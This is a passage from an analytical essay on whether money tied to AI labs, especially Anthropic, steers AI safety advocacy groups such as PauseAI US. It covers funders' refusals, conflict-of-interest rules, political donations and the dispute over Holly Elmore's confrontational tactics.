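The hedge has practical weaknesses. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn admitted that his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's stock-market listing should make its shares easier to sell. The hedge also pays least if campaigners win a pause, because AI shares would presumably fall. Tallinn could therefore lose money if groups like PauseAI US succeed. SFF supported PauseAI US anyway, although Tallinn leaves the choice of grantees to others.

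### How Open Philanthropy explains its refusals

In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team wrote publicly to correct what they saw as misconceptions about its grants. They said the team turns down the vast majority of proposals, for many different reasons, and that most of the guesses they had heard about particular refusals were wrong. Sometimes the team had other priorities that quarter, or thought a different funder would suit the applicant better.

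The same staff member said that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks to humanity without adequate precautions, and that Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly propose policies that nearly all of these companies seem to oppose. A list of examples of staff and grantees criticising the labs mistakenly included journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, an error the staff member corrected. The remaining examples still count against any claim that Open Philanthropy's money silences everyone who takes it.

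The staff member's reply also came close to endorsing PauseAI US's independence, saying that some groups may prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. Open Philanthropy's staff recommend grants to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, whose own preferences also affect funding decisions. Good Ventures had told them, for example, that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. When Elmore told donors in 2024 that Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons", she may have been describing a donor's caution about politics, which might have nothing to do with Anthropic.

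Coefficient Giving's concern for its image could be another reason. Its *AI Program Update* (2025), published shortly before the organisation changed its own name, announced that it was renaming its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Because its AI grants go mainly towards reducing risks, some people had concluded that it opposed AI development, although it considered itself "strongly pro-technology". The programme still mainly funds technical research, policy work and training aimed at preventing catastrophe, and the announcement takes no position on a pause. A funder this keen not to look opposed to AI has an obvious motive for avoiding a group called PauseAI, though Elmore would say that such worries are how capture happens.

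Coefficient Giving can no longer cite a shortage of money as a reason to turn down PauseAI US. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI in 2026 and said they needed more people to give it away. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than 360 times PauseAI US's annual budget. If Coefficient Giving refused a proposal from PauseAI US today, the reason would have to be a lack of staff time, a low opinion of the proposal, or reluctance to be associated with it.

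Elmore also objects that when such programmes train people in EA to do technical safety work, in practice they send them to frontier labs, which makes the field "a talent program for Anthropic". Carlsmith partly agrees. He considers the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic a real concern, though he knowingly added to it.

### Conflict rules for staff and donors

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to list the financial interests and relationships, including those with close friends and romantic partners, that could affect their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The organisation's lawyers can then recommend that the person inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and the organisation discourages them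 from joining the boards of groups it funds or might fund. These rules do more than Karnofsky's disclosures because they can take a decision away from the person with the conflict. They also cover friendship, which Elmore too considers a possible source of bias.

But the lists are internal, so outsiders cannot check how well the system works. The policy applies to "team members", and the public summary does not mention the donors' investments. A grantmaker with no ties to Anthropic could follow every rule and still recommend grants to a foundation whose owners had invested in Anthropic.

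Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, once sat on Anthropic's board. He resigned, saying the seat conflicted with his employer's policy advocacy. This shows that the two organisations were close, and that he took the conflict seriously enough to leave the board.

The current chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor in September 2026, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He also said that you don't necessarily want companies regulating themselves. He was answering a question about the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI and did not discuss pause campaigns.

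### Elmore's accusation

Elmore says that Open Philanthropy's staff lied to her for Anthropic's sake and tried to make her feel stupid so that she would drop the idea of a pause. This is much more specific than a complaint about influence, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have answered it publicly. The staff member's general account of refusals came out before she made the accusation in this form, and did not mention her.

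In a discussion of PauseAI US's finances, one reader said a funder's refusal may only mean the proposal fell just short of the bar. But this does not fully answer Elmore's complaint that the reasons she heard were false.

Showing that would take evidence of what the staff thought at the time. Even if they did mislead her, they may have done it to avoid an argument or to spare a first-time founder's feelings, as people who reject proposals often do. The ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic make her suspicion reasonable, but they do not prove that the staff lied, or that they did so to benefit Anthropic. If she published the answers she received, other people could at least judge whether they were as nonsensical as she says. Coefficient Giving could help by stating whether it would fund a well-run campaign for a pause.

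## What the evidence shows about money, credibility and cost

### Does lab-linked money steer advocacy?

If it does, groups that want binding rules for the labs should struggle to raise money. One such group, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied Congress for mandatory audits of the most advanced AI systems, backed by a small government office with the power to block a release. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. In a 2025 appeal, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that traditional donors would not fund it any further and that it would close in 30 days unless someone else did.

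Green-Lowe wanted the government to be able to order a pause if it ever decided that private companies should not be building superintelligence, but the group was not campaigning for one. So a group with milder demands than PauseAI US also ran short of money, as one would expect if donors dislike binding rules of any kind.

Donors may have had more ordinary reasons to refuse. The centre began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and most of them soon left. Green-Lowe wrote every funding application himself until October 2024. The centre was also a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Donors had not always refused, since the centre had enough funding for its staff to reach ten in January 2025. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing why each donor said no.

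Michael Dickens, a donor who reviewed 28 organisations in late 2024, wrote that Open Philanthropy seemingly did not want to fund any AI policy group that openly put existential risk first, or any group that worked against AI companies. He wanted to fund groups that did both, and his five favourites included PauseAI US and the Center for AI Policy. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the funder had just recommended a grant to another of the five, Palisade Research. Dickens said he knew of no explicit blacklist and treated an Open Philanthropy grant as only weak to moderate evidence against a group.

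The Palisade grant refutes the claim that Open Philanthropy would fund nobody Dickens admired. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the funder prefers people who study the danger to people who campaign against the companies. Outsiders can't test that claim because they see only the grants, not the rejected applications, so they can't tell whether Open Philanthropy turned campaigners down more often or received fewer applications from them.

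Anthropic's political giving is better evidence of what a lab will pay for. In early 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and passes money to three super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on election advertising. Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that the company had barred the group from using its gift to influence federal elections, although many news outlets had assumed the money was for election ads. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. The restriction may therefore reflect legal advice more than any view about how far a campaign should go.

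It also left the group considerable freedom. Public First Action ran advertisements praising Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and urging voters to call him about AI safeguards. Such advertisements do not necessarily count as political activity under tax law. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

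The other side has AI money too, and more of it. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that backs candidates who favour weaker regulation, claims to have raised $125 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic is paying to promote regulation that powerful people in its own industry oppose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lab money only buys silence.

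But Anthropic chose a group that already wanted the sort of rules Anthropic supports, which fits the theory that lab money works by selection. This does not show that the money changed anyone's position, and neither do the Center for AI Policy's troubles or Dickens's observation. Better evidence would be a group that softened its demands after taking a large gift, or one that lost its funding soon after attacking a lab. Public First Action would be worth watching for either, because Anthropic's gift would be about 40% of the nearly $50 million that its leader, Brad Carson, said it had raised.

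The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 are the main evidence on the other side. More than 1,200 signed within a day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

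The signers did not call for a pause or ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He thought they wanted the option of slowing down later, with help from an outside party. He cannot speak for all 1,200 signers, and a few Anthropic employees had separately signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

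The request is still useful to PauseAI US, because a treaty that nobody can verify would not hold for long. It is also close to what Green-Lowe wanted a year earlier, when his group was running out of money, which was to give governments the means to stop and let them decide later whether to use them. So people on a lab's payroll can publicly support something that might one day cost their employers a great deal. They stopped short of the demand that would cost their employers most immediately, as Elmore would have predicted, but they would also have stopped there if they thought a pause was premature. Because they are employees, their statement is weak evidence of how grant-funded nonprofits behave.

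### Do ties cost advocates credibility?

Opponents evidently think funding ties affect a group's credibility, since they bring them up. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, published an investigation titled *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). It reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms.

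A hostile reporter could include PauseAI US under that headline without getting a fact wrong, because "allies" is a broad term and PauseAI US has taken grants from SFF and FLI, which are both linked to Anthropic through Tallinn. Its independence from the labs and from Open Philanthropy would be a good answer, but most people who saw the headline would never hear it. An attack shows what the attacker expects to work, but not whether any reader came to trust these groups less.

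Criticism from people who care about AI safety is more informative, and it has focused more on secrecy than on where the money came from. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for passing its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name. Because of the restriction on Anthropic's gift, that money must have come from other donors. Six donors gave directly to the super PACs and so had to be named. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and another Anthropic researcher. The largest of the six, Michael Cohen of UC Berkeley, gave $500,000 and said using a nonprofit that hides its donors "seems pretty standard".

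Leading the Future names everyone who gives to its super PAC, although it also funds a nonprofit that does not name its donors. Transformer found the contrast embarrassing for Public First Action, which lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue. A group could meet this objection by publishing its donors' names, including Anthropic's, without refusing anyone's money.

Lab money can even add to a group's standing. Transformer argued that the belief that Anthropic was behind Public First Action made the group look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future, and may have reassured politicians that supporting regulation would not lose them an election. It had this effect even though the group could not spend Anthropic's money on election campaigning. But politicians were judging how much the group could spend, while Elmore is talking about whether people should believe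 what an advocate says. The same donation could make a group look better funded and give people less reason to believe it.

Green-Lowe complained that the press used to depict AI safety advocacy as a "naive or corrupt pet project sponsored by billionaires with vested interests". He said that after his staff spent time getting to know reporters, the coverage shifted to what they were proposing. If he is right, funding ties hurt advocates' standing with journalists, but patient work can repair much of the harm. However, he was asking for donations when he wrote this, so he had good reason to credit his own staff.

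Refusing lab money does not guarantee respect either. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a sympathetic reader asked why FLI's statement on superintelligence had attracted so much more support than a similar one from the international PauseAI. Maxime Fournes, who runs that organisation, answered that FLI had far greater reach, having spent $17 million in 2024. He added that people like Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle-ground position. For such people, the risk to credibility comes from being associated with protesters. If the signatories of FLI's statement knew about its connection to Tallinn, it evidently did not deter them.

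PauseAI US has also lost some trust for reasons unrelated to money. In February 2024 it organised a protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools, and was in talks about preventing suicide among veterans. A critic who runs another AI safety organisation said some of the protesters felt deceived when they learned this. Dickens looked into the dispute, thought it less serious than the critic did, and kept PauseAI US among his favourites.

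These episodes involve reporters, politicians, experts and donors, and none of them measures the trust of the general public. Researchers could measure it by showing the same warning about AI to three randomly chosen groups. They would tell one group that the speaker owned Anthropic shares, tell another that the speaker had no ties to any lab, and tell the third nothing. They would then compare how many people in each group believed the warning and wanted Congress to act on it. Disclosing the shares could raise or lower those numbers. A second test would be worth running with a speaker who works for a nonprofit on a lab-linked grant, since that is the situation most AI safety groups face.

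### What has independence cost?

Elmore also faced personal consequences. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that the EA Forum's moderators had reprimanded her for being upset that many of its users were "the problem". She mostly stopped commenting there, although the forum's readers were the sort of people she needed as donors.

The damage to her organisation became clearer in 2026. By early September the international PauseAI had publicly disendorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, citing attacks on people's character. The international group's leaders said they would keep pointing out harmful actions, but that the movement would not win "by vilifying the people we’re trying to bring to the table". They saw such attacks as contrary to their commitment to nonviolence. They also believed that the AI safety community was starting to come round to a pause, and they wanted to make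 it easy for people to change their minds. They did not object to how PauseAI US raised money.

The quarrel had been building for some time. Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, had complained about Elmore in the comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal. He said she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. He said he had asked both organisations to object and both had refused. Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, defended her in the same discussion. He argued that people who join AI companies hear almost nothing but praise on social media, and that there is value in someone telling them they are doing wrong.

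Elmore had already answered complaints of this kind. "There is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique," she wrote, because the people who don't want to hear it are in the wrong. She also said that her posts represent the worldview of PauseAI US, so it is hard to treat them as purely personal. One reader summarised her wider case: this is an emergency, polite criticism is easy to ignore, an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and public attacks bring in donations and recruits. PauseAI US could check the last claim by comparing its donations and sign-ups before and after she names someone.

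Several people who dislike Elmore's methods still thought the international group had drawn the line in the wrong place. They said that people's actions are among the best evidence of their character, and that a movement forbidden to mention character will struggle to warn anyone about a dishonest executive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a critic of the labs, also did not endorse all of international PauseAI's reasoning, but he said that in its position he would be "frantic to sever ties". So the split is not simply between people who like the labs and people who oppose them.

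Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees also has a practical drawback. One reader took the call to include safety researchers, and pointed out that they might produce papers campaigners could show to politicians, but would be less inclined to help people who want to put them on trial. Another reader replied that asking for a trial is lawful, which is true, but that doesn't make the researchers more willing to help. The call is also hard to reconcile with Elmore's own invitation to lab staff to bring her damaging information.

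### The reported ban on advocacy grants

A commenter on the disendorsement blamed funders for part of the trouble. The commenter said SFF had stopped all funding for advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, defined broadly enough to include a joke in which a fictional character advocates violence. According to the commenter, SFF told the international PauseAI that this was why it could not have a grant, and funders were angry largely because of PauseAI US.

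The public record only partly bears on this. In its 2026 call for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) invited groups doing "policy advocacy" to apply to its climate round and groups doing "legislative advocacy" to apply to its animal welfare round, both funded by Tallinn. So SFF did not object to advocacy in general that spring. It could still have excluded advocacy on AI, changed its mind later, or told applicants something it did not publish. SFF has also recommended about $1.6 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI, though possibly before any restriction.

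If the commenter is right, this would be better evidence of steering than anything known about Open Philanthropy, because a rule against AI advocacy excludes pause campaigns however well they are run. The reported rule on violence suggests a different concern, since even a funder with no AI shares might have wanted to avoid angry campaigns after the attack on Altman's home in April.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced pledges to match donations from other people in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, partly to make the groups it supports more independent. How much this reduces their reliance on SFF depends on the matching rate. When SFF's funder adds 50 cents to each outside dollar, he supplies a third of the money raised this way, but when he adds three dollars, he supplies three quarters.

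### Refusing the money without attacking the staff

Politeness has not brought the international PauseAI much money. It had operated since 2023 on less than $600,000 in total, across more than 15 countries, and in mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes expected the money to run out that October. They needed $300,000 a year just to survive. PauseAI US, whose leader is ruder, has an annual budget of $440,000.

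That comparison does not show that hostility brings in donations. American donors may be richer or more interested, and because the two groups share a name, each can lose donors over what the other does. Kasten said he would not give the international group a dollar while it kept the name. Elmore's reputation can also attract donors. One reader of the same appeal was looking for causes that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money", and thought PauseAI US might be an especially good fit because of Elmore's views on working at Anthropic.

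Elmore's hostility to lab staff does not follow from refusing their employers' money. The international PauseAI makes nearly the same public claim as PauseAI US, that it has no stake in an AI company and is therefore free to say what it believes. It also promises, in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, to be respectful and to act in good faith. PauseAI UK will accept donations from lab employees and still campaigns for a pause. Elmore took SFF's grants, and they do not seem to have softened her.

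Elmore's premise about friendship connects the two in her thinking, because it makes avoiding lab staff part of being independent. But a judge can step aside from a friend's case without denouncing the friend, and Elmore could keep the same distance from lab staff without calling any of them a sellout.
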